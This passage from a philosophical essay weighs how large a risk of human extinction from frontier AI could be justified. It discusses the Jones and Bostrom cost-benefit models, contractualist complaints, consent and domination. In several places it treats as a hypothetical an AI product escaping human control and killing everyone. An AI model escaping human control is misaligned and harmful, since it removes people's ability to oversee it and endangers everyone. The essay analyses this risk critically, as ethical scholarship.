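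The assumption of independence is doubtful, because the safety of all the releases might depend on one unknown fact, such as whether current training methods produce systems that stay under human control as they become more capable. In the extreme case, either every release is safe or the first one is fatal, and the total risk stays at 2% however many there are. Surviving the early releases would then be good evidence that the later ones are safe. But later models are more capable, and a method that works on a weak system may fail on a strong one. In either case, Häggström is right that a limit does little unless it applies to the whole series of releases and to all the companies together.

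### What could justify a large risk

The benefits of taking such a risk could be very large. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and ageing. A 1% chance of extinction has an expected toll of 80 million deaths, which is about as many people as now die in sixteen months. If advanced AI could end most ordinary deaths, getting it a year and a half sooner might save as many people as the 1% risk would be expected to kill.

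*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) models the trade-off between economic growth and extinction risk from AI. In the simplest version, AI raises growth to 10% a year but adds a 1% chance of extinction for each year that society uses it. Society should stop using AI when another year of growth is no longer worth another 1% chance of extinction. That point depends on the ratio of the value people place on a year of life to what they spend in a year. Jones puts this ratio at about six in the United States today, and with these inputs society should stop when it reaches ten.

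How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Economists often use a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. The ratio then rises so slowly that society should use AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a total extinction risk of about one in three. If extra money loses its value faster, so that well-being has a ceiling, society should stop after four and a half years, with incomes up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not use AI at all, even on the logarithmic scale.

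Jones says that his yearly risks are "completely made up", so none of these results is a recommendation. His second model, which has a single risk at the start, is more useful. If well-being has a ceiling and AI only speeds up growth, the largest risk worth taking is between 2% and 5%, depending on how quickly extra money loses its value. Even infinite wealth raises this to at most 7%. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 instead of 100, the largest risk worth taking rises to between 26% and 29%.

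Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this thought much further. He compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will die without it, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so x must be below 97.1%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would still be 33.3%.

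Someone who doesn't value all 1,400 years equally might have a cut-off below 97%, but it could still be high. If they thought such a life only twice as good as 40 more years, they would break even at a 50% risk of death. The cut-off would fall to 1% only if they thought it barely better. A considerable risk is therefore worth taking for a person who cares only about their own lifespan and believes Bostrom's assumptions.

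However, these cut-offs are break-even points, so a risk of 97% would cancel the entire gain. They also don't account for how the deaths are distributed across people. Bostrom notes that the probability can be read as the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, an AI certain to kill 96% of people would pass the test if the remaining 4% lived for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise, but hardly anyone would consider that outcome a success. This objection to adding up gains and losses across people also applies to Jones's model.

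In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Häggström objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and largely ignores their preferences. He expects that few ordinary people would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He may be right, although many people have never seriously considered such an offer. They may also want things that a lifespan model leaves out, such as having their children outlive them.

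### Whether waiting makes AI safer

Both the 97% figure and Jones's cut-offs compare using AI with never using it. A patient who could have the same operation next year from a better surgeon has a third option, which is to wait. A risk worth taking when the only alternative is never using AI may be indefensible if a short delay would remove most of it.

Bostrom also models how long to delay for safety research. Suppose the risk of extinction starts at 20% and research reduces it by a tenth each year. Waiting the first year lowers the risk by two percentage points. During that year, about 2.5% of people die of other causes and lose their chance of a much longer life, though there is a 20% chance that extinction would have prevented it anyway. The gain and the loss are almost equal, so the best delay is only about eight months. If research halved the risk each year, the best delay would be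 2.6 years.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds that the best delay before launch varies enormously with the assumptions. When the starting risk is 1%, launching at once is best in nearly every case. When the risk is 50% and research makes no progress, launching at once is still best if a year of life in the distant future counts as much as a year now. If people discount future years by 3% annually, the best choice in the same case is never to launch. A discount rate seems a weak basis for a decision that could determine whether humanity survives.

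Bostrom suggests being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a finished system to study and test, so he favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing, often for a few months or years, before full deployment. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret programmes or less careful countries. A weakness of his plan is that it relies on developers being willing to stop when they have the most to lose by it, and on the finished system being safe enough to study.

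Earlier models had already shown that the tolerable risk depends heavily on timing. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), it can easily be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. But people who care mainly about their own survival should be willing to accept a higher risk, because they may not live to see a safer launch. This weakens the argument that developers will be careful because they would die too. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), a later extension of Jones's model, also looked at pauses. Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, and the new results favoured a pause in some cases.

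### Whether future generations count

Bostrom openly counts only people who are already alive. This is surprising because much of his earlier work is about people who might live in the future. Häggström suspects that the restriction lets Bostrom disown conclusions that policymakers may take literally.

The answer changes greatly if future people count as much as people alive today. In earlier work, Bostrom conservatively estimated that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. On that estimate, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives instead of 8,000. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 6 billion people would die during a century's delay. So it would be worth waiting a hundred years to reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million, provided that the wait did not create other dangers of the same size.

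Parfit argued for counting future generations by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. He believed the difference between the two wars was far greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild and civilisation might last for a very long time.

One reply is that people who never exist cannot miss anything, so extinction harms only those it kills. This is a serious position, but even someone who holds it may have to give the future some weight, because many people alive today want humanity to continue. Another reply is that such large numbers bring back the problem of Pascal's mugger, in which tiny probabilities of enormous stakes dominate decisions. This reply has less force when the risk is several percent.

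Jones found that when AI offers only wealth, giving more weight to the future lowers the tolerable risk, in the limit to zero. But when AI also halves the death rate, more weight on the future raises the tolerable risk to above 90%, because every later generation gets the longer lives too. This result assumes there is no other way to get those longer lives. If humanity could have the same medicine fifty years later at a lower risk, later generations would lose almost nothing by the delay and would be much more likely to exist.

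Someone who counts only existing people and believes that superintelligence will soon make lives many times longer can defend a risk of mass death of several percent, perhaps much more. If they also count future people, they should accept far less risk whenever waiting would reduce it. Neither view justifies a risk that a developer could easily remove.

### No agreed criterion for frontier AI

The limits people have set or implied differ by a factor of nearly a trillion, but they measure different things. HSE's figures are the maximum risk allowed each year, while those from Jones and Bostrom are the largest one-off risks that the benefits would justify.

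| Basis | Probability | Expected deaths if everyone is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's criterion for 50 deaths, extended in proportion | 1 in 800 billion a year | 0.01 a year |
| Compton's threshold, as Buck reported it | 3 in a million | 24,000 |
| HSE's limit for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 800,000 a year |
| Aaronson's Faust parameter | 2% | 160 million |
| Jones, faster growth only (well-being has a ceiling) | 4.9% | 392 million |
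| Jones, faster growth and half the death rate (same ceiling) | 29% | 2.3 billion |
| Bostrom, 1,400 years of life against 40 | 97.1% | 7.8 billion |

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen frontier AI developers promised to define their own thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, found no common definition or scale for deciding which risks are intolerable. They give advice on how to set thresholds, including leaving generous safety margins, but do not set the thresholds themselves.

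More than a year later, Ziosi and colleagues found that companies still relied mostly on capability thresholds. Under this approach, a company adds safeguards or holds back a model once it can do something dangerous, such as give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. Testing for a capability is easier than estimating a probability of mass death. But the danger also depends on who can use the model and how well the world can defend itself, so a company can follow its thresholds without stating how large a risk it is willing to impose.

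Some companies treat the thresholds as points at which to stop, while others use them to decide which safeguards to add. Few explain how to combine separate risks, so a model could pass the test for each risk and still be too dangerous overall.

Ziosi and colleagues also criticize the growing use of "marginal risk", the risk a model adds compared with a baseline such as a competitor's model or the company's previous one. If companies' rules allow each new model to be 10% riskier than the last, they also allow the twenty-fifth successor to be more than ten times as risky as the original. In American aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures, and manufacturers have to meet it.

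People also disagree about what makes a risk acceptable, so better measurement alone would not settle how large a probability is tolerable. Van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, lists nine principles from the literature, including that the benefits outweigh the harms and that the people exposed have agreed. One proposal for handling this disagreement is to score each option by every moral theory and weight the scores by how likely each theory is to be right. Van de Poel rejects it because the theories have no common scale, and because a weighted average can't be justified to the public by reasons that anyone actually believes. He would rather decision-makers work out a position in which their principles fit their judgements about particular cases, so that they can explain it to the people who bear the risk.

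## Whether each exposed person could reasonably reject the risk

Bostrom's break-even points come from adding up gains and losses across people. Contractualism, the moral theory that T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), rules this out. On Scanlon's test, an act is wrong if someone affected could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. A developer planning a dangerous training run would therefore have to be able to justify it separately to each person it endangers. The test is whether people could reasonably object, which is different from whether they have actually consented.

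Two rules determine whether an objection is reasonable. First, people may object only on their own behalf, so many small complaints never add up to a large one. Second, nobody can reasonably reject a principle for burdening them if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) retells Scanlon's example of Jones, a worker who has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is getting extremely painful electric shocks. He can be freed only by interrupting a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes, which would upset millions of viewers. If their disappointment were added together, enough viewers would outweigh Jones's pain, and he would be left there. Scanlon instead compares Jones's complaint with each viewer's separately, and Jones's is always stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains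 that a reasonable viewer would withdraw the objection on learning about Jones, whereas nobody can withdraw a pain because someone else's is worse.

Scanlon's test applies to general principles, so a company can't ask for permission for only its own next model. If a principle lets one company impose a 2% risk of extinction for the sake of a better product, it lets every competitor do the same with every release. People can then object to the accumulated risk of all those releases.

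### Complaints before and after the fact

Everyone knows what will happen to Jones, but a developer doesn't know whether its model will kill anyone. Contractualists disagree about how strong a complaint people have when harm is only possible. Ex ante contractualists consider each person's prospects beforehand and discount the harm by how unlikely that person is to suffer it. Ex post contractualists consider how people will end up and give the eventual victim's complaint full weight.

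The philosopher Johann Frick defends the ex ante version with a case called Mass Vaccination, which Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out in order to criticise it. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine, and there is time to produce only one of three:

- The paralysing vaccine saves every child but leaves each of them with one paralysed leg.
- The risky vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others.
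- The selective vaccine leaves 999,000 children unharmed but is certain to fail 1,000 others, whom the doctors can already name because of their genes.

The risky and selective vaccines both lead to about 1,000 deaths, but Frick thinks they are morally very different. He first considers what would be best for a single child. Rüger calls her Ann, and supposes that a healthy life is worth 10 to her, a life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The paralysing vaccine is worth 8 to Ann, and the risky one 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so anyone who cared only about her would choose the risky vaccine. The same is true for every other child, so the doctors could tell even the parents of a child who died that they had done what was best for that child on the evidence they had. If they chose the selective vaccine, they could not say this to the parents of the 1,000 named children who would die. Frick therefore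 prefers the risky vaccine to the paralysing one, and the paralysing one to the selective one.

This appealing argument can justify very large risks. On Rüger's illustrative numbers, the gamble would be better for Ann than a paralysed leg as long as her risk of dying stayed below 20%. At 19%, about 190,000 of the million children would die.

In 1998, Sophia Reibetanz argued for the ex post version with a case that Suikkanen (2019) describes in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to hit it. A villager could remove the mine, but would catch pneumonia in the bad weather. The explosion would do ten times as much harm as the pneumonia. Each labourer has only a 1% chance of hitting the mine, so each one's discounted complaint is a tenth as strong as the villager's, and on the ex ante version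 the villager may stay in bed. Reibetanz thinks this is wrong, because one labourer will suffer a serious injury, and not knowing which one is no reason to treat the injury as smaller. By the same reasoning, an ex post contractualist chooses the paralysing vaccine, because the risky one is practically certain to kill at least one child.

Michael Otsuka develops this thought in *Risking life and limb* (2015) with cases about a comet. As Steuwer recounts them, the government can avert a disaster by releasing either a hazard that causes one man in Florida, Bob Johnson, to lose a leg, or one that kills exactly one of forty million Californians. In Dust, the victim will be the one Californian with a certain genetic predisposition. In Wheel, a giant roulette wheel in the sky picks the victim at random. Otsuka thinks that Bob should lose his leg in both cases. Each Californian's risk is only one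 in forty million, but one of them will certainly die.

### Named victims and falling debris

Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante version because it seems to allow rules that everyone can expect to benefit from beforehand, even if those rules will seriously harm some people. Suppose a society picks a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments. Before the draw, everyone might expect to gain, because the research would improve medicine and hardly anyone would have to take part. After the draw, the researchers must force identifiable people to suffer for everyone else's benefit, and the ex ante version seems to give those people no grounds for complaint.

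Frick replies that each step must be justifiable to each person at the time someone takes it. The draw may pass this test, but the experiments don't, because by then the subjects know what will happen to them.

That deals with the experiments, but much still depends on whether anyone can identify the victims. Rüger imagines that the doctors' computer system breaks down after they have tested the children's genes. They still know that the selective vaccine will fail exactly 1,000 children, but no longer know which ones. Each child now has a 0.1% risk of death as far as anyone can tell, so on Frick's reasoning the vaccine becomes acceptable. The vaccine would become unacceptable again if someone restored the database, although the same children would die either way. It is hard to see why a computer failure should make the vaccine easier to justify to those children.

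The usual objection to the ex post version is that it would forbid much of modern life. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, supposes that ten million people live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling aircraft parts, so about ten will probably be hurt. One of them might lose an arm, while a ban on flying would burden any one passenger much less. If the larger individual burden takes priority, air travel has to stop, and so do most large construction projects. Scanlon, who first defended the ex post version, has since moved to the ex ante one. Endörfer still prefers the ex post version, partly because he thinks that paying the victims can make some of these activities acceptable.

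Steuwer adds that the ex post verdict can depend on who makes the decision. In his example, every Californian will lose a little finger to polluted groundwater unless the authorities treat it with a chemical that gives each resident an independent one-in-forty-million chance of dying. Across the state, the chance that someone dies is about 63%. In Santa Barbara County, with some 450,000 residents, it is just over 1%. An ex post contractualist might therefore have to forbid the state to use the chemical but allow each small county to use it, even though each resident's risk would be the same. A developer could exploit this by releasing a product one town at a time.

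### Whether the numbers come back in

Fried argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that neither version offers a workable alternative to counting numbers. She objects that the ex ante version "proves too little". People who don't know how a rule will turn out for them will usually favour the rule that does the most good overall, since it gives them the best prospects. If rescuers can save either five people or one, someone who could end up in either group is five times as likely to be among the five. Contractualists who reason this way therefore reach roughly the same conclusions as they would by adding up the benefits.

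Fried thinks the ex post version "proves too much", because almost every activity eventually kills someone, and that person could have vetoed it. She calls the result "moral gridlock", a phrase she borrows from the philosopher John Broome. Many contractualists try to avoid it by giving full weight to harms that are certain to happen and discounting those that are not. Fried objects that no real harm is ever quite certain, and that how certain it looks depends on how one describes the act. A flu vaccine that kills one person in a million poses a tiny risk to each patient, but if ten million people get it, about ten of them will die. Scanlon would interrupt the match to save Jones, yet he would allow a company to build new transmission towers with reasonable precautions, even though some of the workers would probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's.

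Fried is right about risks that everyone shares and everyone benefits from. She accepts that ex ante contractualism can differ from adding up everyone's expected harms and benefits when some people face worse prospects than others from the start, but she thinks such cases are rare. Frontier AI could easily be one of them. If the gains went mostly to founders and shareholders, a bus driver in Nairobi could have a strong complaint even if the total expected benefit were positive.

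### Eight thousand deaths or a small chance of eight billion

Suppose two AI products each expose all eight billion people to a one-in-a-million chance of death. The first sometimes causes fatal errors in places such as hospitals. These deaths are independent, so it will almost certainly kill about 8,000 people. The second has a one-in-a-million chance of escaping human control and killing everyone, but it will most likely kill no one. The expected number of deaths is 8,000 in both cases.

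An ex ante contractualist sees no difference between the two products, because each person's chance of dying is the same. An ex post contractualist distinguishes them because the hospital product is certain to kill people, and even a single victim has a full-strength complaint against dying. The other product will probably have no victims, so it may seem reasonable to discount each person's complaint to a millionth of its full strength. An ex post contractualist would then be much more lenient towards the product that might kill everyone.

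How far this follows depends on what makes a harm foreseeable. Endörfer says a harm is foreseeable if each of *n* people has roughly a 1-in-*n* chance of suffering it or, put another way, if it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it. Below this threshold, he allows that ex post contractualists might discount the harm. But the two formulas give different results for correlated risks. The uncontrollable product's one-in-a-million risk is 8,000 times higher than one in eight billion, so the deaths it might cause are foreseeable by the first formula. They are not foreseeable by the second, because there is only a one-in-a-million chance that anyone dies.

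Steuwer examines a smaller version of this problem in his case Gas, where the government can save Bob Johnson's leg by releasing a gas that has a one-in-forty-million chance of killing all forty million Californians. He thinks an ex post contractualist should want both to discount a complaint by the chance that the harm won't happen and to treat equal numbers of expected deaths equally, which is impossible in Gas. The expected number of deaths is one, as in Wheel, but even the worst-off Californian has only a one-in-forty-million chance of dying. The gas is as hard to justify as the wheel only if we add up forty million tiny complaints. Steuwer sees no principled way to allow this while refusing to add up the complaints of the football viewers.

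He concludes that ex post contractualists have to permit the gas. They must then give more weight to the risk of a first death than to the risk of any further deaths alongside it. He considers this a serious problem for their view, since a death is just as bad for the person who dies however many others die too.

Otsuka seems to favour equal treatment. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, quotes him as saying that the relevant factor in his cases becomes "simply the expected number" of people who would suffer the harm. On that basis, the two AI products would be equally hard to justify. But Francis does not attribute this conclusion to Otsuka, because Otsuka wasn't discussing cases in which probably nobody would be harmed.

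Francis himself thinks the lenient verdict is a mistake. He imagines a choice between saving a hundred Texans from certain death and removing a one-in-ten-thousand chance that eight million New Yorkers will all die. Removing the risk would save 800 lives in expectation, but the most popular ex ante and ex post views favor saving the Texans, because each New Yorker's claim is so weak. Francis would discount each claim by its probability but still add the claims together, so that enough small risks of death could outweigh certain deaths, though no number of missed football matches could outweigh a life.

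Steuwer had already raised a problem for this sort of proposal. Suppose a doctor can save only one of two dying patients, and saving the first would require calling an ambulance, which has a tiny chance of killing a bystander. If even the smallest risk of death counts, the doctor must save the second. Steuwer finds it implausible that such a trivial risk should decide who lives. That result is odd, but it seems easier to accept than treating a small chance of eight million deaths as irrelevant.

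Steuwer's own theory is a third version of contractualism, in which the strength of a victim's complaint depends on whether the victim is doomed or merely luckless. The Californian with the genetic predisposition in Dust is doomed, because the facts already settle who will die. That person's complaint counts in full even though nobody knows who they are. The victim of the wheel is luckless and had an excellent chance of surviving, so Steuwer would save Bob's leg in that case. The distinction matters little in the case of an uncontrollable AI. If a trained model's dangerous tendencies are already fixed, either everyone is doomed or nobody is, and the developer has no particular victim whose complaint it must count in full.

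The leniency is a flaw if contractualism is meant to cover all of morality. Scanlon intended it to cover only what people owe to one another, and Steuwer accepts that a large enough loss can override individual complaints, much as it can override rights. So one can still object to a small risk of extinction on other grounds, such as the number of people who would die. Within contractualism, the interests of future generations provide weaker grounds for objecting. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, argues that people in the far future typically have only extremely weak claims to efforts that would reduce catastrophic risk for them, whether one judges ex ante or ex post.

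The choice between the ex ante and ex post versions matters less for AI risk than for vaccines or air travel. When a risk is perfectly correlated, the worst-off person's chance of dying is the same as everyone else's, so discounted complaints are equally strong on both versions. At estimated probabilities of 1% or 10%, these complaints are not trivial. A 1% chance of death is ten times the risk that Frick would accept for the children to save their legs. Whether people could reasonably reject such a risk depends on what they would get in return.

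### A healthy woman and a dying patient

Suppose Lena is 20, healthy, and can expect to live another 60 years. Omar has a currently incurable illness and one year to live. If a new AI system works as its developer hopes, Lena gains only half a year of life expectancy, because ordinary medicine would have improved by the time she needed it. Omar may be cured and live for ten years. If the system fails, everyone dies at once.

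On the ex ante version, the strength of each person's complaint is the years of life they can expect to lose, Lena if the developer goes ahead and Omar if a ban stops it. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, for example, going ahead reduces Lena's life expectancy from 60 years to 0.9 × 60.5, or about 54.4. It raises Omar's from one year to nine if the system would certainly cure him when it works.

| Chance that everyone dies | Chance of curing Omar if the system works | Lena's expected loss if the developer goes ahead | Omar's expected loss if it stops | Larger complaint |
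|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 0.1 years | 8.9 years | Omar's |
| 10% | 100% | 5.6 years | 8.0 years | Omar's |
| 10% | 5% | 5.6 years | 0.3 years | Lena's |

In the middle row, Omar has the larger complaint even if he is the only dying patient and the other eight billion people are all in Lena's position. Comparing people one at a time protects Jones from the football fans, but here it would allow a 10% chance of killing everyone for the sake of one man's cure. Adding up the losses would rule this out. People who want to stop a risky AI project therefore can't rely on contractualism to support their case.

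Lena could object that the developer would be killing her, whereas it would only be failing to save Omar. Scanlon's theory allows this objection, since people may have stronger reasons to reject a principle that lets others kill them than one that lets others leave them without help. If Lena's loss counted double, it would come to about 11 years and outweigh Omar's eight. But the rule that the larger burden wins doesn't settle whether her loss should count for more, or how much more.

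The benefits might also be much larger than the table assumes. If successful superintelligence gave everyone the 1,400 years that Bostrom imagines, Lena would expect to gain from going ahead as long as the risk was below about 96%. She would then have no complaint based on her own life expectancy, although she might care about other things, such as who makes the decision.

All of this assumes that the only alternative is to do without the system. Suppose a narrower medical AI could cure Omar this year without endangering anyone. He could expect ten more years of life with the narrower system and nine with the dangerous one, so he would have his own reason to reject the 10% risk, as Lena does. If the safer cure were two years away, he would die before it arrived, and his complaint against waiting would be as strong as before.

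## Whether consent is needed, and what could count as consent

Nobody has asked Lena or Omar whether the developer may go ahead. Their consent could make a large moral difference. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient does something seriously wrong even if the operation succeeds, but the same operation is ordinary medicine if the patient has agreed to it. If everyone at risk from frontier AI had given that kind of permission, few could complain about the risk.

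Medicine has the most developed rules on consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how the Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments, declared the voluntary consent of the human subject "absolutely essential". For consent to be valid, patients must understand what the doctor proposes and how risky it is, be capable of deciding, and be free to refuse.

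A frontier developer would struggle to meet any of these conditions. It can't tell people the odds, because nobody knows them. This might not rule out consent, since volunteers in drug trials also accept unknown risks, provided that the researchers admit how little they know. Capacity is a bigger problem. More than two billion of the people at risk are children, and although parents can agree to treatment for a child, they normally do so for that child's benefit. Freedom to refuse is the hardest condition to meet. A patient can avoid the risks of an operation by declining it, but people who refuse to accept the risk of an AI catastrophe would still be exposed to it.

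### Why medical consent does not scale

A developer could respect a refusal only by stopping. If it needed permission from all eight billion people, and only one in a million said no, there would be 8,000 refusals. Häggström points out that giving everyone a veto would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people. But he also quotes Hansson's view that anything weaker does not deserve the name "informed consent", because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

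The nearest earlier case is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming. One proposal is to spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The philosopher Wong explains in *Consenting to Geoengineering* that this would affect people everywhere for generations. Its effects are deeply uncertain, and nobody could opt out. Under the Oxford Principles, a leading set of guidelines for the field, researchers should notify and consult the people affected and "ideally" obtain their prior informed consent. Wong thinks getting this consent from everyone is practically impossible.

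A universal veto also favors doing nothing over acting. If the sea were about to flood someone's island, geoengineering might be their only hope, just as the new AI system might be Omar's. A single comfortable person on high ground could block it for everyone. Universal consent therefore can't be required for every risky project. But a developer without it lacks the simplest justification for imposing a risk and needs another. Several weaker kinds of consent might seem to provide one.

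### Consent by using the products

More than a billion people use AI, and most of them have clicked "I agree", but only to a company's terms of service. Consent by use also leaves out everyone who doesn't use AI, which includes most people in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America and nearly all small children. Green (2023), in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, makes the same point about self-driving cars. The buyer signs forms that the pedestrian whom the car might hit never sees.

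Using a chatbot is hardly evidence of accepting the danger either. Continuing to fly is some evidence that people accept the risk of dying as passengers in a plane crash, because they could avoid that risk by not flying. But someone who cancels a chatbot subscription is in just as much danger from a catastrophe as before. Even a person who thinks the developers are behaving monstrously has little to gain by boycotting them unless a great many others do the same.

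A more sophisticated version of the argument infers consent from the risks people already accept. If they accept a certain risk of death on the roads, or in return for higher wages, perhaps they have implicitly accepted equal risks from other technologies. Wong objects that this requires an objective measure of whether two technologies are equally risky, and that no such measure can capture deep uncertainty. The argument also assumes that people apply the same values in every part of their lives and never change them. A miner who accepts a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of death for better pay has not agreed to the same chance that his children will die with him. Wong adds that this approach gives the decision to the experts who infer consent, so the people at risk lose their say.

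### Tacit consent to a government

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people tacitly consent to obey a government by living in its territory, or even by travelling on its roads. A developer could use this idea to argue that the people around it have accepted its work, because the work is legal and they accept the legal system.

In 1748 David Hume gave the classic reply to the claim that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He said one might as well claim that a man freely consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left. Some people who dislike their country's traffic laws or taxes can at least emigrate. But moving from California to Kenya offers no protection against human extinction, so staying in California cannot count as accepting the risk.

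Even if Hume was wrong about tacit consent, it would cover only the people who live under the government in question. The United States has about 4% of the world's population. A bus driver in Nairobi who has never lived there can't vote there and receives few of the benefits that are supposed to bind residents to American law. Residence also can't show consent from children, who have not chosen where to live, or from people not yet born.

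### Hypothetical consent

Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under suitable conditions, such as being fully rational and well informed. It is the only substitute for actual consent that could include everyone, since one can ask what a baby, a foreigner or a person born in 2150 would accept. Doctors rely on something similar when they operate on an unconscious accident victim.

Doctors treat an unconscious victim without his consent because he can't answer and needs help at once. If he wakes up and refuses, they can't insist that a more rational version of him would have said yes. Most adults at risk from frontier AI can answer, and a developer could try asking at least some of them.

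Wong raises the deeper difficulty that nobody has actually agreed to anything. If a risk is acceptable because fully rational people would have good reasons to accept it, those reasons alone seem to justify it, and appealing to consent adds nothing. Everyone must also be able to accept the conditions, but people disagree about what makes a life or a society good. Omar might accept a 10% chance of catastrophe for a cure, and Lena might refuse it, without either being irrational.

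Consent is particularly hard to apply to future people. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argues that appeals to the consent or presumed consent of later generations rest on philosophical confusion. Extinction makes the problem worse because a person born in 2150 could look back and approve of a gamble that succeeded, but would not exist to object if it had failed. Asking only the people who exist after a success would therefore give a biased answer. Future people's interests have to count in some way other than through their consent.

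### Democratic authorisation

Democracies regularly impose risks on people who voted against them. A government can build an airport without every resident's permission, and many people would accept that as legitimate if the process was fair. Häggström concludes that medical consent is the wrong model for large engineering projects, but he thinks AI companies need the population's collective consent. This would take elections centred on AI risk and an electorate that understood the subject. He wrote in August 2025 that neither existed.

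The American midterm elections of November 2026 were not much closer to this ideal. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that AI data centres played a prominent part in major races. But a vote about a data centre may be about jobs or electricity bills. Few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, so a vote for one of them is hard to read as permission to risk mass death.

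Wong shows that what counts as democratic authorisation depends on one's idea of democracy. Supporters of participatory democracy want everyone subject to a decision to take part in the deliberation, which leads back towards explicit consent. Supporters of representative democracy may be satisfied if legitimate institutions decide. Wong discusses a proposal for making decisions about geoengineering in this way, through institutions that must represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights.

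Both conditions are hard to meet. No existing legislature represents everyone whom an AI catastrophe could kill. An American law could authorise the risk on behalf of American adults at most. A treaty would cover more people, but many of them have no real vote at home. Children and future generations would have to rely on the conscience of others. The condition about rights matters because a majority vote can't make everything permissible. If 51% of a town voted to play Russian roulette with all the residents, the other 49% would still have a complaint.

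Democratic authorisation is still the most useful of the four substitutes, even if it isn't really consent. Unlike terms of service and thought experiments, it can give people the power to impose conditions on a developer and to change them later.

### Domination as a separate complaint

Suppose a developer has an excellent safety team and has reduced the risk of mass death to one in a million. It could still dismiss the team tomorrow, and nobody outside the organisation could stop it. People who depend on the developer's good behaviour may have a complaint about its power, however small the risk.

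Maheshwari and Nyholm's *Dominating Risk Impositions* (2022) explains this complaint as one about domination. Someone is dominated when another person has the power to interfere with them and they have no control over how that person uses it. The standard example is an enslaved man whose kind master lets him do as he likes. Even if the master is very unlikely to interfere, the man is still unfree because everything he does depends on the master's goodwill.

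Maheshwari and Nyholm apply this to residents of Chandler, Arizona, who in 2018 threw rocks at Google's self-driving cars and slashed their tyres. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother complained that nobody had asked the family whether they wanted to be "part of their beta test". The company had far more power than the residents, who depended on it for their safety on the streets. Its power was also arbitrary, which in this theory means that the people subject to it did not control its use. The same three features are present when a frontier developer decides alone how much testing a model needs before release.

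This account explains why a pure risk can wrong someone who never finds out about it, and why good management is not a full answer. The one-in-a-million developer is much less dangerous than a reckless competitor, but its outside critics may have no more control over it than over the competitor. The problem remains even though the developers are also at one another's mercy. Maheshwari and Nyholm imagine two drunk drivers who endanger each other, and they think each dominates the other.

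The account may condemn too much, since careful drivers, and even people playing frisbee in a park, put others at some risk without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination may count against these activities but be outweighed by their benefits. This is sensible, but it fits badly with their earlier statement that domination is likely to make a risk impermissible whatever the benefits. If the benefits of driving can outweigh domination, a developer can argue that the benefits of AI do too. Domination is therefore better understood as a serious reason against imposing a risk than as another form of veto.

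A developer could also reduce this problem without abandoning its work. Maheshwari and Nyholm suggest giving people at risk a role in decisions, including the chance to contest them and hold decision-makers accountable. An independent regulator with the power to stop a training run would help, if the public could control the regulator. The bus driver in Nairobi would still depend on the goodwill of a foreign state unless her own government had some say.

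The account also has gaps. Maheshwari and Nyholm follow the philosopher Philip Pettit, who meant his theory to describe how adults should treat one another. Babies and people not yet born can't control a developer under any political system, so the wrong of endangering them must have another explanation, such as a failure of care.

### Deciders, beneficiaries and the people at risk

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) apply the idea to AI by asking who decides about a risk, who benefits from it and who is exposed to it. A mountaineer climbing alone has all three roles. When the roles fall to different people, some depend on the decisions of others, and this dependence can turn into domination.

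One of their two examples is a robotaxi. The company that develops it decides how it drives, while the passengers benefit from the ride and share the danger. Douglas and colleagues think the company does not dominate its passengers, because they chose to get in and the company is accountable to them. They think it does dominate pedestrians and other drivers, because those people made no such choice, can't keep the robotaxi off their roads except by campaigning for a ban, and face as much danger as the company decides on within the limits set by traffic law.

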